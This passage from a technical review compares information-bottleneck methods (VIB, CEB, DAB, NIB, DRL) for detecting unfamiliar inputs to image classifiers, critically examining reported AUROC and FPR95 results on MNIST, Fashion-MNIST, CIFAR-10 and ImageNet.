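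The rate is worse than entropy at detecting ordinary classification errors. Its AUROC was 84.7%, compared with 91.2% for the entropy of the same VIB network and 91.3% for the entropy of the ordinary network. Temperature scaling does even worse, at 74.7%, because it can move likely errors down the ranking. For example, it lowers the image with logits (10, 9, 0), although that image is the more likely error. A VIB network therefore provides entropy for detecting errors and the rate for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but an ordinary network also provides two such scores if engineers compute its entropy at two temperatures.

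It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the bottleneck penalty. The VIB decoder mixed five softmax outputs and averaged its predictions over a few dozen random representations, which works like a small ensemble. The ordinary network had a single softmax and no averaging. This difference might account for some of the ten-point gap between the two unscaled entropies on MNIST digits. *Gated Information Bottleneck for Generalization in Sequential Environments* (2021) compared VIB with a standard network on the same pair of datasets, using a confidence score, and found no gain, with both networks correctly sorting 83.2% of the images into familiar and unfamiliar.

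### How much compression is too much?

Alemi and colleagues did not report their value of $\beta$ or any repeated runs. Fischer, a co-author of the 2018 paper, reported some of each in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020). Fischer trained four networks of each type on Fashion-MNIST, with a four-dimensional representation and a marginal of 240 Gaussians. The detection tests used one weakly compressed VIB model and one strongly compressed one, with $\beta$ of about 0.018 and 0.5 respectively in the convention used here. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

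| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network, entropy | VIB rate, β ≈ 0.018 | VIB rate, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 93.5% / 35.8% | 100% / 0% | 57.1% / 80.6% |
| MNIST digits | 88.4% / 59.0% | 100% / 0% | 66.7% / 12.3% |
| Upside-down clothing | 88.6% / 66.8% | 100% / 0% | 52.7% / 17.3% |

With weak compression, the rate was perfect on all three sets, far better than in 2018. The ordinary network's entropy also did better on MNIST digits, reaching 88.4%, up from 73.2% in 2018, although both were small networks of the same family trained on the same pictures. That 15-point gain is nearly as large as the 19.5 points by which the rate beat entropy in 2018, so a weak baseline may explain much of the earlier margin.

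The AUROC and FPR95 figures for strong compression are inconsistent. On upside-down clothing, an FPR95 of 17.3% means that 95% of familiar pictures score below the threshold and 82.7% of unfamiliar ones score above it. The unfamiliar picture therefore scores higher in at least 0.95 × 0.827, or 79%, of all pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, so the AUROC cannot be 52.7%. The same calculation for MNIST digits gives a minimum AUROC of 83%, but the reported value is 66.7%. At least one of the two columns must be wrong. Strong compression made the rate worse than the ordinary network's entropy on both sets by AUROC, although the rate remained much better by FPR95.

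Only the result for noise is internally consistent, and in that test strong compression ruined detection. Fischer also found that the strongly compressed models classified noticeably less accurately, and concluded that discarding information the labels require harms detection, while keeping extra information may not.

### Handwritten digits with one class missing

None of these tests included a near-OOD set with new classes. Flipped clothing looks like the training data but contains no new kind of garment. Gondkar, Radha and Deng (2026), in *VNDUQE*, held out one MNIST digit and trained on the other nine. Their intended application is industrial inspection, where an unknown type of defect should trigger a resource-intensive new simulation rather than a forced classification.

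Their network closely followed the original MNIST design, with 256 dimensions and a standard normal marginal. They compared $\beta = 0.001$ with $\beta = 0$, so the baseline is an uncompressed VIB model rather than an ordinary network. Both versions classified about 98.4% of familiar digits correctly. In the main experiment, the missing digit was 8, and the other unfamiliar images were Fashion-MNIST clothing and two kinds of noise. The table gives AUROC, and its last column is for a rule that flags an image if either the rate or the entropy is too high.

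| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence, β = 0 | Softmax confidence, β = 0.001 | Entropy, β = 0.001 | Rate, β = 0.001 | Either alarm, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing digit (8) | 89.4% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 68.8% | 86.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 74.2% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 80.8% | 94.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.8% | 56.7% | 56.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform noise | 88.4% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 100% | 100% |
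| Average | 85.0% | 72.3% | 72.4% | 87.4% | 95.3% |

Gondkar and colleagues conclude that the rate suits far-OOD inputs and entropy suits near-OOD ones. The near-OOD claim is well supported within MNIST. They repeated the experiment with each digit missing in turn, using shorter training runs, and entropy beat the rate for all ten. Entropy averaged 90.7% and never fell below 87.4%. The rate averaged 72.6%, ranging from 50.9% (about chance) when 0 was missing to 84.4% when 9 was missing. The main experiment left out 8, the digit that gave entropy its best result of the ten, so it somewhat overstates how well entropy performs.

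Eights even had a lower average rate (13.4) than the digits the network was trained on (16.0). Gondkar and colleagues suggest that the encoder can compress an 8 easily because its loops also occur in 0, 6 and 9, but that the decoder cannot assign it clearly to one class because this combination of loops was absent from training. The VIB loss has no term that prevents an unfamiliar input from getting a low rate.

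Another possible explanation is that an 8 falls between the clusters of known digits, near the origin, where a standard normal marginal gives low rates. Its entropy would also be high there, even if the encoder had not recognised any loops. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

The lower average is also hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 68.8%, which implies that an 8 usually has a *higher* rate than a known digit. Both can be true if the distributions are very skewed, for example if a few known digits have very high rates. Gondkar and colleagues do not discuss the mismatch.

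The evidence for the far-OOD half of their claim comes almost entirely from noise images. These had average rates of 4,939 and 8,987, so any sensible threshold separates them from digits. But a detector that only measured average brightness would also separate uniform noise from digits, because most of a digit image is black. Fashion-MNIST is a more realistic far-OOD set for a digit classifier, and entropy beat the rate on it by 7.2 points.

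The division of labour also differs from the earlier results. On Fashion-MNIST, Alemi and colleagues found that the rate detected every unfamiliar set better than the VIB network's entropy did, including both kinds of flipped clothing, and Fischer found the same. The marginal may explain the difference, because a learned mixture like theirs can give inputs between the classes a high rate, whereas a fixed standard normal tends to give them a low one. However, flipped clothing is not a new class, and none of these papers compared the two marginals on the same missing class.

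### The claim for a combined score

The either-alarm rule averages 95.3% AUROC, ten points above the uncompressed baseline, and Gondkar and colleagues present this as their main result. The average depends heavily on the choice of test sets, because two of the four are noise and the rate has a perfect AUROC on both. On the other two, the rule averages 90.5%, compared with 91.1% for entropy alone.

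Compression also created part of the problem that the combination solves. It reduced the AUROC of softmax confidence for detecting noise from about 88% to between 51% and 57%, which is close to guessing. The rate makes up for this loss, but a user who relied only on softmax confidence would detect noise less reliably than before compression.

On the missing digit, the combination is worse than entropy alone, at 86.3% against 94.1%. Adding the rate also adds its false alarms, and it improves detection little on this set. The best case for the combination is Fashion-MNIST, where it reaches 94.7%, above either score alone, so the two scores must be detecting partly different pictures.

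Gondkar and colleagues also report results at a fixed threshold. They treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their "true positive rate at 5% false positive rate" is the share of unfamiliar images caught when the detector flags 5% of familiar ones. Subtracting it from 100% gives FPR95 as defined here. The baseline's reported 60.1% becomes an FPR95 of 39.9%, and the combination's 92.0% becomes 8.0%.

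These two numbers are not comparable, because the baseline's single alarm flags 5% of familiar digits and the combination probably flags more. Each of the combination's two alarms has a threshold that flags 5%, so together they flag between 5%, if they always go off for the same digits, and 10%, if they never do. If they were independent, the total would be 9.75%. Gondkar and colleagues do not report the actual total. They also do not explain how they obtained an AUROC for the combination, which would require varying both thresholds together in some specified way.

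For the paper's intended use, catching new types of defect, the average is less relevant than the result on the missing digit, because a new defect resembles a missing digit much more than it resembles random noise. The paper states that the combination would catch 92% of new defects, compared with 60% for the baseline. On the missing digit, the combination caught 77.6% and the baseline 70.5%. Even this seven-point gain may have come with up to twice as many false alarms.

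### Colour photographs

On CIFAR-10, the rate has no advantage even on far-OOD inputs. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) includes a test of VIB on CIFAR-10 against the house numbers of SVHN, using a small fully connected network and three values of $\beta$, each with and without dropout (randomly switching off units during training). After training on 40,000 images, the rate's AUROC, averaged over four runs, ranged from 34% to 58% across these settings. The entropy of the same VIB networks gave 62% to 69%, and the entropy of ordinary networks gave 65% to 71%.

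An AUROC of 34% means that house numbers usually had a *lower* rate than the CIFAR-10 images. Fischer notes a similar failure in generative models, which learn a probability density over images: they can assign a higher likelihood to an entirely different dataset than to the one they were trained on. The rate relies on a density model of representations, so it can fail in the same way. However, the classifiers were only 46% to 54% accurate, and a stronger encoder might have done better.

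Apostolopoulou and colleagues tested a much stronger one in 2024. They inserted a bottleneck just before the last layer of a Wide ResNet 28-10, a large convolutional network, and trained it on CIFAR-10. The representation had eight dimensions and the marginal was a mixture of ten Gaussians. Accuracy was 95.9%, against 96.2% for the ordinary network. They list VIB among the methods that measure distance from the training data, so its novelty score was presumably the rate. The table gives AUROC with the reported spread over ten runs. The last row comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, with a single learned Gaussian as the marginal.

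| Network | SVHN (far-OOD) | CIFAR-100 (near-OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% ± 0.4 | 89.2% ± 0.2 |
| VIB, ten Gaussians | 71.5% ± 8.1 | 66.3% ± 4.5 |
| VIB, one Gaussian | 90.6% ± 5.2 | 74.6% ± 2.3 |

The mixture version of VIB scores 24 points below the ordinary network on house numbers (SVHN) and 23 points below it on CIFAR-100. The ordinary network's score is not unusually high, since *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports 93.9% on SVHN for the maximum softmax probability of a network with the same architecture. VIB's results on SVHN varied by about eight points, against less than half a point for the ordinary network, so a single VIB run is weak evidence of how well the method works.

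Eight dimensions are enough for good detection, at least with a different way of learning the marginal, so the narrow representation alone may not explain the plain bottleneck's trouble telling a house number from a lorry. Apostolopoulou and colleagues' modified bottleneck also used eight dimensions, and it detected unfamiliar images better than the ordinary network did. It deteriorated badly only when they reduced the representation to two dimensions.

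Sampling error is another possible cause. Under a mixture marginal, the rate is an estimate from random draws, and Apostolopoulou and colleagues used only one draw per image. If the encoder's distribution is much narrower than the marginal, a single-draw estimate in eight dimensions has a standard deviation of about 2 nats. Averaging over 32 draws, close to the few dozen that Alemi and colleagues used, would reduce it to about 0.35 nats. An error of 2 nats would not matter for noise images with rates in the thousands, but it could easily change the order of images whose rates are close together.

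Training with a single draw cannot be the whole cause either, because the modified bottleneck was also trained that way. Its novelty score, however, has an exact formula and needs no random draws. The rate under a single Gaussian marginal also has an exact formula, and VIB with that marginal did 19 points better on house numbers than VIB with the mixture. Sampling noise in the mixture's score would explain this pattern, although the two VIB versions also differed in how their marginals were trained.

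Apostolopoulou and colleagues blame the low scores on house numbers on training with ordinary gradient descent. They plotted which test images fell closest to each of the ten Gaussians and found that this training had put several classes in the same Gaussian. Such a marginal describes the training data poorly, so distance from it does not reliably indicate that an input is unfamiliar. But a single Gaussian mixes all ten classes by construction and still did better, so mixed classes cannot be the main reason for the low scores. Scoring the trained mixture networks again with several dozen draws per image would show how much of the gap is due to sampling noise, without retraining.

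On ImageNet, Apostolopoulou and colleagues compared their modified bottleneck only with an ensemble, not with plain VIB. In May 2026, Gondkar and colleagues still listed CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as future work.

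## How has the bottleneck been changed to keep what detection needs?

Researchers have explained the plain bottleneck's failures in two ways. Some blame the marginal, because a single distribution cannot describe varied training data, so distance from it is a poor measure of novelty. Others blame compression itself, because it removes features that would distinguish an unfamiliar input. Each explanation has led to its own changes to the bottleneck. Fischer argued nearly the opposite about compression, that networks detect unfamiliar inputs badly because they keep too much information.

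### A codebook instead of one marginal

In the earlier example with cats at $(2, 0)$ and dogs at $(-2, 0)$, a single Gaussian marginal was densest in the empty space between them. Apostolopoulou and colleagues' Distance Aware Bottleneck (DAB) replaces that single Gaussian with a codebook of $k$ Gaussians, $m_1, \dots, m_k$, called codes. The encoder maps each training input to its own Gaussian, and the codebook summarises all of these with a few representative codes.

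The distance from an input to code $j$ is a KL divergence, like the rate:

$$D_j(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e(z \mid x) \,\|\, m_j(z))$$

DAB does not assign an input to one code outright. It divides the input among the codes, with weights that fall exponentially with distance:

$$w_j(x) = \frac{\pi_j \, e^{-\alpha D_j(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i \, e^{-\alpha D_i(x)}}$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the average weight of code $j$ over the training set, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the weights favour the nearest code. The novelty score is the weighted average distance to the codebook:

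$$s_{\mathrm{DAB}}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j(x) \, D_j(x)$$

Suppose the codebook has one code centred on the cats and one on the dogs, all standard deviations are 0.5, both codes have the same average weight, and $\alpha = 1$. A cat at $(2, 0)$ is 0 nats from the cat code and 32 nats from the dog code. Almost all its weight goes to the cat code, so its score is practically zero. An unfamiliar input at $(0, 0)$ is 8 nats from each code, so its score is 8. The gap is smaller for the rate under a mixture of the same two Gaussians, which is 0.69 nats for the cat and about 5.4 nats for the unfamiliar input.

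The choice of $\alpha$ matters. At $\alpha = 0$ the weights would ignore distance, so the cat would score 16 (the average of 0 and 32) and the unfamiliar input only 8. Apostolopoulou and colleagues saw a milder effect on CIFAR-10, where AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 75.6% with $\alpha = 0.1$ but at least 92.2% with every value they tried from 1 to 10.

The training loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid z)\big] + \beta \, I(X; J) + \alpha \beta \, \mathbb{E}_x\big[s_{\mathrm{DAB}}(x)\big]$$

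The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, $J$ is the code assigned to an input, so this term penalises assignments that depend heavily on the input. The third term pulls training inputs towards the codebook.

Each training cycle has four updates:

1. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder while the codebook stays fixed.
2. The formula above gives new weights $w_j(x)$ for the training inputs.
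3. The codes move to fit the inputs assigned to them. Gradient descent adjusts their means, and a closed formula gives their covariances.
4. Averaging the new weights over the training set gives new values of $\pi_j$.

The method is much like soft clustering, but it groups Gaussians rather than points. It doesn't use class labels to assign codes, so the number of codes need not match the number of classes, and the method also works for regression.

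With $k = 1$, every input has a weight of 1 on the only code, so $I(X; J)$ is zero and the loss is the VIB loss with penalty weight $\alpha\beta$. At the other extreme, a codebook with one code per training input could copy every encoder output and would compress nothing.

### What the codebook gains

The table extends the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison by Apostolopoulou and colleagues and again uses AUROC. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) is a rival method that fits a Gaussian to each class's features.

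| Method | SVHN (far-OOD) | CIFAR-100 (near-OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.6% | 89.2% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 97.0% | 91.6% |
| DDU | 98.1% | 89.4% |
| One code (VIB) | 90.6% | 74.6% |
| DAB, five codes | 96.8% | 91.2% |
| DAB, ten codes | 98.6% | 92.2% |

Going from one code to ten adds 17.6 points on CIFAR-100, which is good evidence that a single Gaussian describes CIFAR-10 badly. With five codes, test images of cats and dogs fell closest to the same code, as did those of cars and trucks, and of aeroplanes and ships. With ten, the test images closest to each code came mostly from one class. With more than ten, some codes attracted only a few training images and detection stopped improving.

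VIB with a mixture of ten Gaussians did worse than VIB with one, so adding components is not enough by itself. DAB also assigns inputs to codes differently during training, and its score needs no random draws. The experiments do not separate the effects of these two differences.

DAB's gain over good alternatives is much smaller than its gain over VIB. It beats the ensemble by 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and DDU by 0.5 on SVHN. DAB has far fewer parameters than the ensemble (36.5 million against 182.4 million), but the ensemble classifies slightly better (96.6% accuracy against 95.9%). The comparison does not include nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis distance, which need no special training. Apostolopoulou and colleagues do not seem to have tuned DAB on the OOD test sets, because they report $\alpha = 1$ as their main result even though $\alpha = 2$ did slightly better on both.

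Most of the improvement comes from using the distance to the codebook as the score. The same DAB network, scored by the entropy of its class probabilities, reached 96.4% on SVHN and 89.1% on CIFAR-100, close to the ordinary network's results. The distance is also useful for predicting classification errors, where plain VIB's rate was weak. Its AUROC for this task on CIFAR-10 was 93.0%, against 95.1% for the ensemble.

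Their ImageNet experiment also mainly tested error prediction. They attached DAB to a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, using 1,000 codes and 80 dimensions. For this test they added a loss that pushes misclassified training images away from the codebook. DAB predicted errors with an AUROC of 86.8%, compared with 86.1% for an ensemble.

A smaller test on ImageNet did measure OOD detection, using ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 images outside the ImageNet classes. DAB reached 74.3%, or 73.2% with the ResNet-50 frozen, against 64.2% for the ensemble. That ten-point lead probably overstates DAB's advantage. ImageNet-O contains only images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a known class, which puts scores based on the softmax output of similar networks, such as the softmax entropy used for the ensemble, at a disadvantage.

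*Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (Ardizzone, Mackowiak and colleagues, 2020) proposes another way to describe varied data, an invertible network called IB-INN. The network can recover the input exactly from its representation, in which each class has its own Gaussian. Such a representation would hold unlimited information about the input, so the method adds a little noise to the input to make the bottleneck's penalty finite. The training loss balances modelling the images against separating the classes. The trained network gives a probability density for the image itself, which can serve as a novelty score. But this score may fail in the way Fischer noted for other generative models, which can give foreign images a higher density than familiar ones.

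### The case against compression

A better description of the representations cannot help if the encoder has already made a familiar and an unfamiliar input look the same. Zhao and Cao (2022), in *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that compression makes this likely. Their argument has four steps:

1. Several features of a familiar input usually point to its class. A dog has a dog's head and a dog's body.
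2. A network that compresses its input keeps the features most strongly related to the label and discards those more weakly related to it. It might keep the head and drop the body.
3. An unfamiliar input can have the kept feature without the discarded ones, for example something like a dog's head on an object that is otherwise more like a bag.
4. The network then sees only what it would see in a dog, so it confidently predicts "dog".

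The third step is plausible, and the conclusion follows if the first three steps hold. The second step is the weak one. Zhao and Cao support it with the chain rule of mutual information. With $D$ as the network's representation, the rule gives

$$I(X;Y) = I(D;Y) + I(X;Y \mid D)$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the representation contains at most as much information about the label as the input does. They conclude that it contains too little, but the last term can be zero. If the head alone always identifies a dog, a representation of the head contains all the information about the label, and the body adds none. The equation does not show whether training keeps or discards information about the body.

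So whether networks discard such features has to be tested empirically. The argument that they do is stronger for a heavily compressed VIB than for an ordinary classifier, because the VIB's rate term penalises keeping these features and cross-entropy does not.

### The case for compression

Fischer started from the hypothesis that poor OOD detection, along with overconfidence and vulnerability to adversarial examples, comes from retaining too much information about the training data. The ideal representation would keep exactly the information needed to predict the label:

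$$I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) = I(X;Y)$$

Fischer calls this the Minimum Necessary Information.

The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck (CEB) aims for this point. Since $Z$ depends on the label only through $X$, the information it keeps about the input splits into two parts:

$$I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z \mid Y)$$

The first part is information about the class, and the second is everything else about the input. The ordinary bottleneck penalises both, although it also rewards the first. CEB penalises only the second:

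$$\min \; I(X;Z \mid Y) - \gamma \, I(Y;Z)$$

Substituting the split into the original objective shows that the two objectives are equivalent when $\gamma = 1/\beta - 1$. Fischer's recommended setting, $\gamma = 1$, therefore corresponds to $\beta = 0.5$ in VIB.

The practical difference lies in how each method approximates its objective. VIB compares every encoder output with one marginal. CEB compares it with a distribution $b(z \mid y)$ that depends on the correct class, so the penalty for one training example is

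$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e(z \mid x) \,\|\, b(z \mid y))$$

Each class thus has its own reference Gaussian, much as DAB has several codes, but CEB assigns the Gaussians by label. Because the label is unknown at test time, Fischer trained a separate mixture of 240 Gaussians on the encoder's outputs, without letting it affect the rest of the network, and used the rate under that mixture for detection.

On Fashion-MNIST, CEB with $\gamma = 1$ had an AUROC of 100% for noise, 94.4% for handwritten digits and 90.7% for upside-down clothing. VIB with the equivalent $\beta$ of 0.5 scored between 52.7% and 66.7%. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because the figures, like Fischer's VIB results, are inconsistent. The reported FPR95 for upside-down clothing is 0.0%, which would require an AUROC of at least 95%.

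Even taken at face value, the results do not support the hypothesis that retaining too much information harms detection. If it did, CEB should have detected better than the weakly compressed VIB model, which was perfect on all three sets.

The ordinary network, which has no compression penalty, detected these images less well than CEB. But it has no rate, so Fischer had to score it by entropy, and the gap may reflect the score as much as the amount of information retained. His CIFAR-10 experiments do not help here, because they measured accuracy and adversarial robustness but not OOD detection.

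### A second representation for everything else

If discarded details might be useful, a network can store them separately. The Disentangled Information Bottleneck (DisenIB) has one representation, $Z$, for the class and another, $Z_n$, for the remaining details, known as the nuisance. In a picture of a handwritten 7, $Z$ should encode the digit and $Z_n$ such things as its slant and the thickness of the strokes. The objective is

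$$\max \; I(Z;Y) + I(X; Z_n, Y) - I(Z_n; Z)$$

The first term makes $Z$ predict the label. The second requires that the image can be reconstructed from the nuisance and the true label together, and the third discourages overlap between the two representations.

*Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2023) points out a gap in this objective. Because the reconstruction uses the true label instead of $Z$, an encoder could reach the optimum while predicting the label from one shortcut, such as the dog's head, and leaving the other features related to the class out of $Z$.

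They also found that replacing an image's nuisance representation in DisenIB, $Z_n$, with that of another image could change the reconstruction completely, so $Z_n$ still held much of the image's main content. DisenIB had improved the detection of Gaussian noise on MNIST, but its classification error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 15.2%, the same as plain VIB's. That error measures accuracy under covariate shift rather than OOD detection, and Jeong and colleagues' two main OOD comparisons do not include DisenIB.

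Their own method, the Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck (NIB), reconstructs the input from both learned representations:

$$\max \; I(Z;Y) - \beta \, I(X;Z) - I(Z_n;Y) + \alpha \, I(X; Z, Z_n)$$

The last term requires $Z$ and $Z_n$ together to preserve the image. The term before it removes information about the class from $Z_n$. Features related to the class, including redundant ones, therefore have to go into $Z$. The penalty on $I(X;Z)$ discourages encoding details unrelated to the class in $Z$.

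Jeong and colleagues motivate this with a worst case in which an unknown corruption leaves enough of an image to identify its class, but only in a feature that the encoder ignores. An encoder can guard against every such corruption only by representing every feature related to the class.

The working version adds three losses to VIB. The first measures how well a decoder reconstructs the image. The second uses an auxiliary classifier that is trained to predict the class from $Z_n$, while the encoder is trained to make the classifier's predictions uniform. The third uses a discriminator to push the joint distribution of $Z$ and $Z_n$ towards a standard normal, in which the two are independent. The late layers of a classifier may have lost fine detail, so for convolutional networks, both representations use the mean and variance of the feature maps at several depths.

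The novelty score also has two parts. Leaving out constants,

$$s_{\mathrm{NIB}}(x) = 0.95 \sum_{c=1}^{K} \log p(c \mid x) + \frac{1}{2} \lVert z_n \rVert^2$$

The first part, the Dirichlet score, is low when the classifier gives most classes a probability close to zero, as it usually does for familiar images. The second part is large when the nuisance representation lies far from the origin, since training should have placed familiar inputs near the origin.

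### Where the gain from 78.4% to 87.2% comes from

Jeong and colleagues highlight a result on OBJECTS, a benchmark for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where NIB raised the average AUROC from 78.4% to 87.2%. The familiar images in OBJECTS include corrupted CIFAR-10 images and images from another collection, ImageNet-10, so a detector that reacts to any change in image quality will do badly. The unfamiliar images are handwritten digits, clothing, textures and corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

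The 78.4% comes from an ordinary cross-entropy network scored with SEM, a score introduced with the benchmark. The results being compared therefore differ in both training and score. Averaging the four results for each combination gives a more complete comparison.

| Training | Score | Average AUROC on OBJECTS |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Softmax confidence | 72.3% |
| Cross-entropy | Dirichlet | 77.3% |
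| Cross-entropy | SEM | 78.4% |
| VIB | Softmax confidence | 76.8% |
| VIB | Dirichlet | 79.9% |
| NIB | Softmax confidence | 76.6% |
| NIB | Dirichlet | 82.4% |
| NIB | Dirichlet and nuisance | 87.2% |

VIB with the Dirichlet score exceeds the 78.4% baseline. Replacing VIB with NIB adds 2.5 points under that score but adds nothing under softmax confidence. The nuisance part of the score adds another 4.8 points, mostly from textures, where AUROC rises from 75.0% to 88.9%. The best combination still has an average FPR95 of 61%.

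This pattern does not fit the argument about the dog's head and body very well. By that argument, a fuller set of class-related features in $Z$ should make class predictions better at exposing unfamiliar inputs, but the larger gain came from $Z_n$, from which training had removed information about the class. Details irrelevant to the label seem to help mainly in detecting images whose general appearance is unusual.

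Results on the more common CIFAR-10 tests are similar. With the Dirichlet score, NIB had an AUROC of 90% on house numbers, and VIB had 97%. Adding the nuisance part raised NIB's AUROC to 98%. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD test, NIB scored 86% with or without the nuisance part, slightly below VIB's 88%.

Apostolopoulou and colleagues had earlier measured only 71.5% for VIB on house numbers, with a mixture marginal. Jeong and colleagues got 97% using a different network, a ResNet-18, and scoring the class probabilities. VIB networks can evidently keep enough information to detect house numbers, so the rate may have been the main problem in the earlier test.

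### A second network for the discarded features

Zhao and Cao tried to recover the missing class-related features with another network. Their method, Dual Representation Learning (DRL), leaves a trained classifier unchanged and trains an auxiliary network alongside it. If $D$ is the classifier's representation and $C$ the auxiliary one, the intended objective is

$$\max \; I(C;Y) - \beta \, I(X;C) - \alpha \, I(D;C)$$

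The auxiliary network should predict the same labels from different information. In the dog example, it would learn the body because the first network already uses the head.

The objective is in tension with the example. If the head and the body each identify the class, the two representations necessarily share that information, so $I(D;C)$ cannot be zero. Zhao and Cao say that complete separation is impossible in practice, and they do not compute the mutual information terms. Instead, they build the auxiliary representation from many hypothetical vectors $z_i$, each with weight

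$$w_i = 1 - \epsilon \, z_i^{\top} d$$

where $d$ is the first network's representation of the input. Vectors that resemble $d$ get less weight. If the $z_i$ follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, their weighted average has a closed form:

$$c = \mu - \epsilon \big( \Sigma d + (\mu^{\top} d) \, \mu \big)$$

The auxiliary network outputs $\mu$, and ordinary cross-entropy trains it to classify from $c$. The covariance comes from the first network's representations.

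With the default $\epsilon$ of 0.001, this has only a weak effect, since a vector whose inner product with $d$ is 50 still has a weight of 0.95. The loss also has no term measuring whether the two networks rely on different features, so the construction does not guarantee that the second network will learn the dog's body.

To detect OOD inputs, DRL averages the two networks' class probabilities and uses the highest average as its confidence. Confidence is high when the networks agree on a class and lower when, for example, the first predicts "dog" and the second predicts something else. Zhao and Cao tested this on eight OOD datasets with ResNet-18 networks. The table gives average AUROC.

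| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 78.7% | 75.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 79.9% | 73.1% |
| Gaussian mixture energy | 79.4% | 75.9% |
| DRL | 81.9% | 76.9% |

The gains over softmax confidence are 3.2 and 1.7 points. Unlike NIB, DRL also improves detection when CIFAR-100 is the near-OOD test, from 87.0% to 89.5%. However, Mahalanobis distance beats DRL on photographs of birds with both training sets.

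Part of DRL's gain may come from averaging two networks. Apostolopoulou and colleagues found that an ensemble of five ordinary networks, which were not trained to use different features, improved on a single network by 2.4 points for the same pair of datasets, almost the same as DRL's 2.5. DRL needs only two networks, so its constraint may still contribute something.

### Does compression help or hurt?

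Both too much and too little compression weakened detection in these experiments. Fischer's heavily compressed VIB lost most of its ability to detect unfamiliar clothing and digits. When Apostolopoulou and colleagues reduced the penalty in DAB from $\beta = 0.001$ to $0.0001$, AUROC against CIFAR-100 fell from 92.2% to 70.0%. Increasing $\beta$ to 0.01 lowered AUROC by less than a point.

These results are compatible because the penalty both removes information from the representation and pulls the encoder's outputs towards the marginal or codebook that later serves as the reference for novelty. If the penalty is too weak, the reference describes even familiar inputs poorly, but if it is too strong, the representation may retain too little information to distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Pulling the outputs towards a reference can be useful even when a network retains far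 more information than the label requires. In NIB, for instance, the nuisance representation keeps the details of an image, but training still gives it a known distribution against which a new image can be identified as unusual.

There is weaker evidence that detections are missed mainly because the network discards class-related features. NIB and DRL both try to restore such features, but only DRL improved near-OOD detection, and averaging could explain the improvement. Neither experiment identifies a feature that the original network discarded and shows that restoring it allowed an unfamiliar input to be detected.

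### Making "familiar or unfamiliar" the target

All these methods train for classification and rely on the information they retain also being useful for detection. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* instead defines relevance by the detection task. It extends work that Mondal and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

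The method starts from a trained network and changes none of its weights. Let $Z$ be a feature from that network, and let $W$ be 0 for ID inputs and 1 for OOD inputs. The aim is to find a transformed feature $\tilde{Z}$ that minimises

$$-S(\tilde{Z}) + \lambda \big[ I(Z;\tilde{Z}) - \eta \, I(\tilde{Z};W) \big]$$

$S$ measures the separation between the ID and OOD distributions of the new feature as the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The bracketed term is an information bottleneck with $W$ in place of the class label. Maximising separation alone would be ill-posed, because a transformation could push the two distributions apart without limit.

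Mondal and colleagues can estimate the ID distribution from training data, but not the OOD one, which they have to assume. They also assume that, within each group, the components of the feature vector are independent. This reduces one very large problem to many one-dimensional ones, which they solve by gradient descent on probability distributions.

The solution is random, but averaging it gives a deterministic function that transforms each feature value before a detector computes its score. Engineers already used such functions, called shaping functions, but designed them mostly by trial and error. ReAct, for example, clips large values because unfamiliar inputs often produce unusually high activations. With a limit of 3, a value of 8 becomes 3 and a value of 2 stays the same, so one extreme feature can no longer dominate the score.

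The framework links several of these rules to assumptions about OOD data. Clipping large values corresponds to a stronger bottleneck penalty, which suits noisier OOD inputs. A weak penalty produces functions that decrease at large values. Setting small values to zero, as the ASH method does, corresponds to OOD features with heavier tails (more frequent extreme values). A rule that works well on one set of unfamiliar images may therefore work badly on another, because their features are distributed differently.

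The theory also led Mondal and colleagues to a new piecewise linear function. They compared it with existing methods on the OpenOOD benchmark and on BROAD, a collection that also covers covariate shifts. Out of 21 methods, theirs was the only one to rank in the top three for every dataset and network architecture, though not necessarily first. Engineers can apply it to an existing classifier without retraining.

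The assumptions also limit what the method can detect. A function applied to each feature separately cannot detect an unusual combination of individually normal values, such as a dog's head with no dog's body. No transformation of $Z$ can restore information the trained network has lost, so if two inputs have the same $Z$, every function of $Z$ gives the same output for both, even if only one is in-distribution.

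## How do contrastive losses separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs?

Contrastive losses can influence which features the network keeps during training. Some train the encoder on a task that requires features not needed to predict the class labels, and others group the representations of each class more tightly. Either change might leave unfamiliar inputs further from the training data.

### Two contrastive losses

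The instance-level contrastive loss uses no labels. Training takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies of each, by cropping, flipping or recolouring at random. The encoder $f$ turns each of the $2N$ copies into a representation, and a small extra network, the projection head $h$, maps that representation to a shorter vector. Scaling this vector to length one gives $u_i$ for copy $i$. If copy $j$ comes from the same image as copy $i$, the loss for copy $i$ is

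$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{u_i^{\top} u_j / \tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{u_i^{\top} u_k / \tau}}$$

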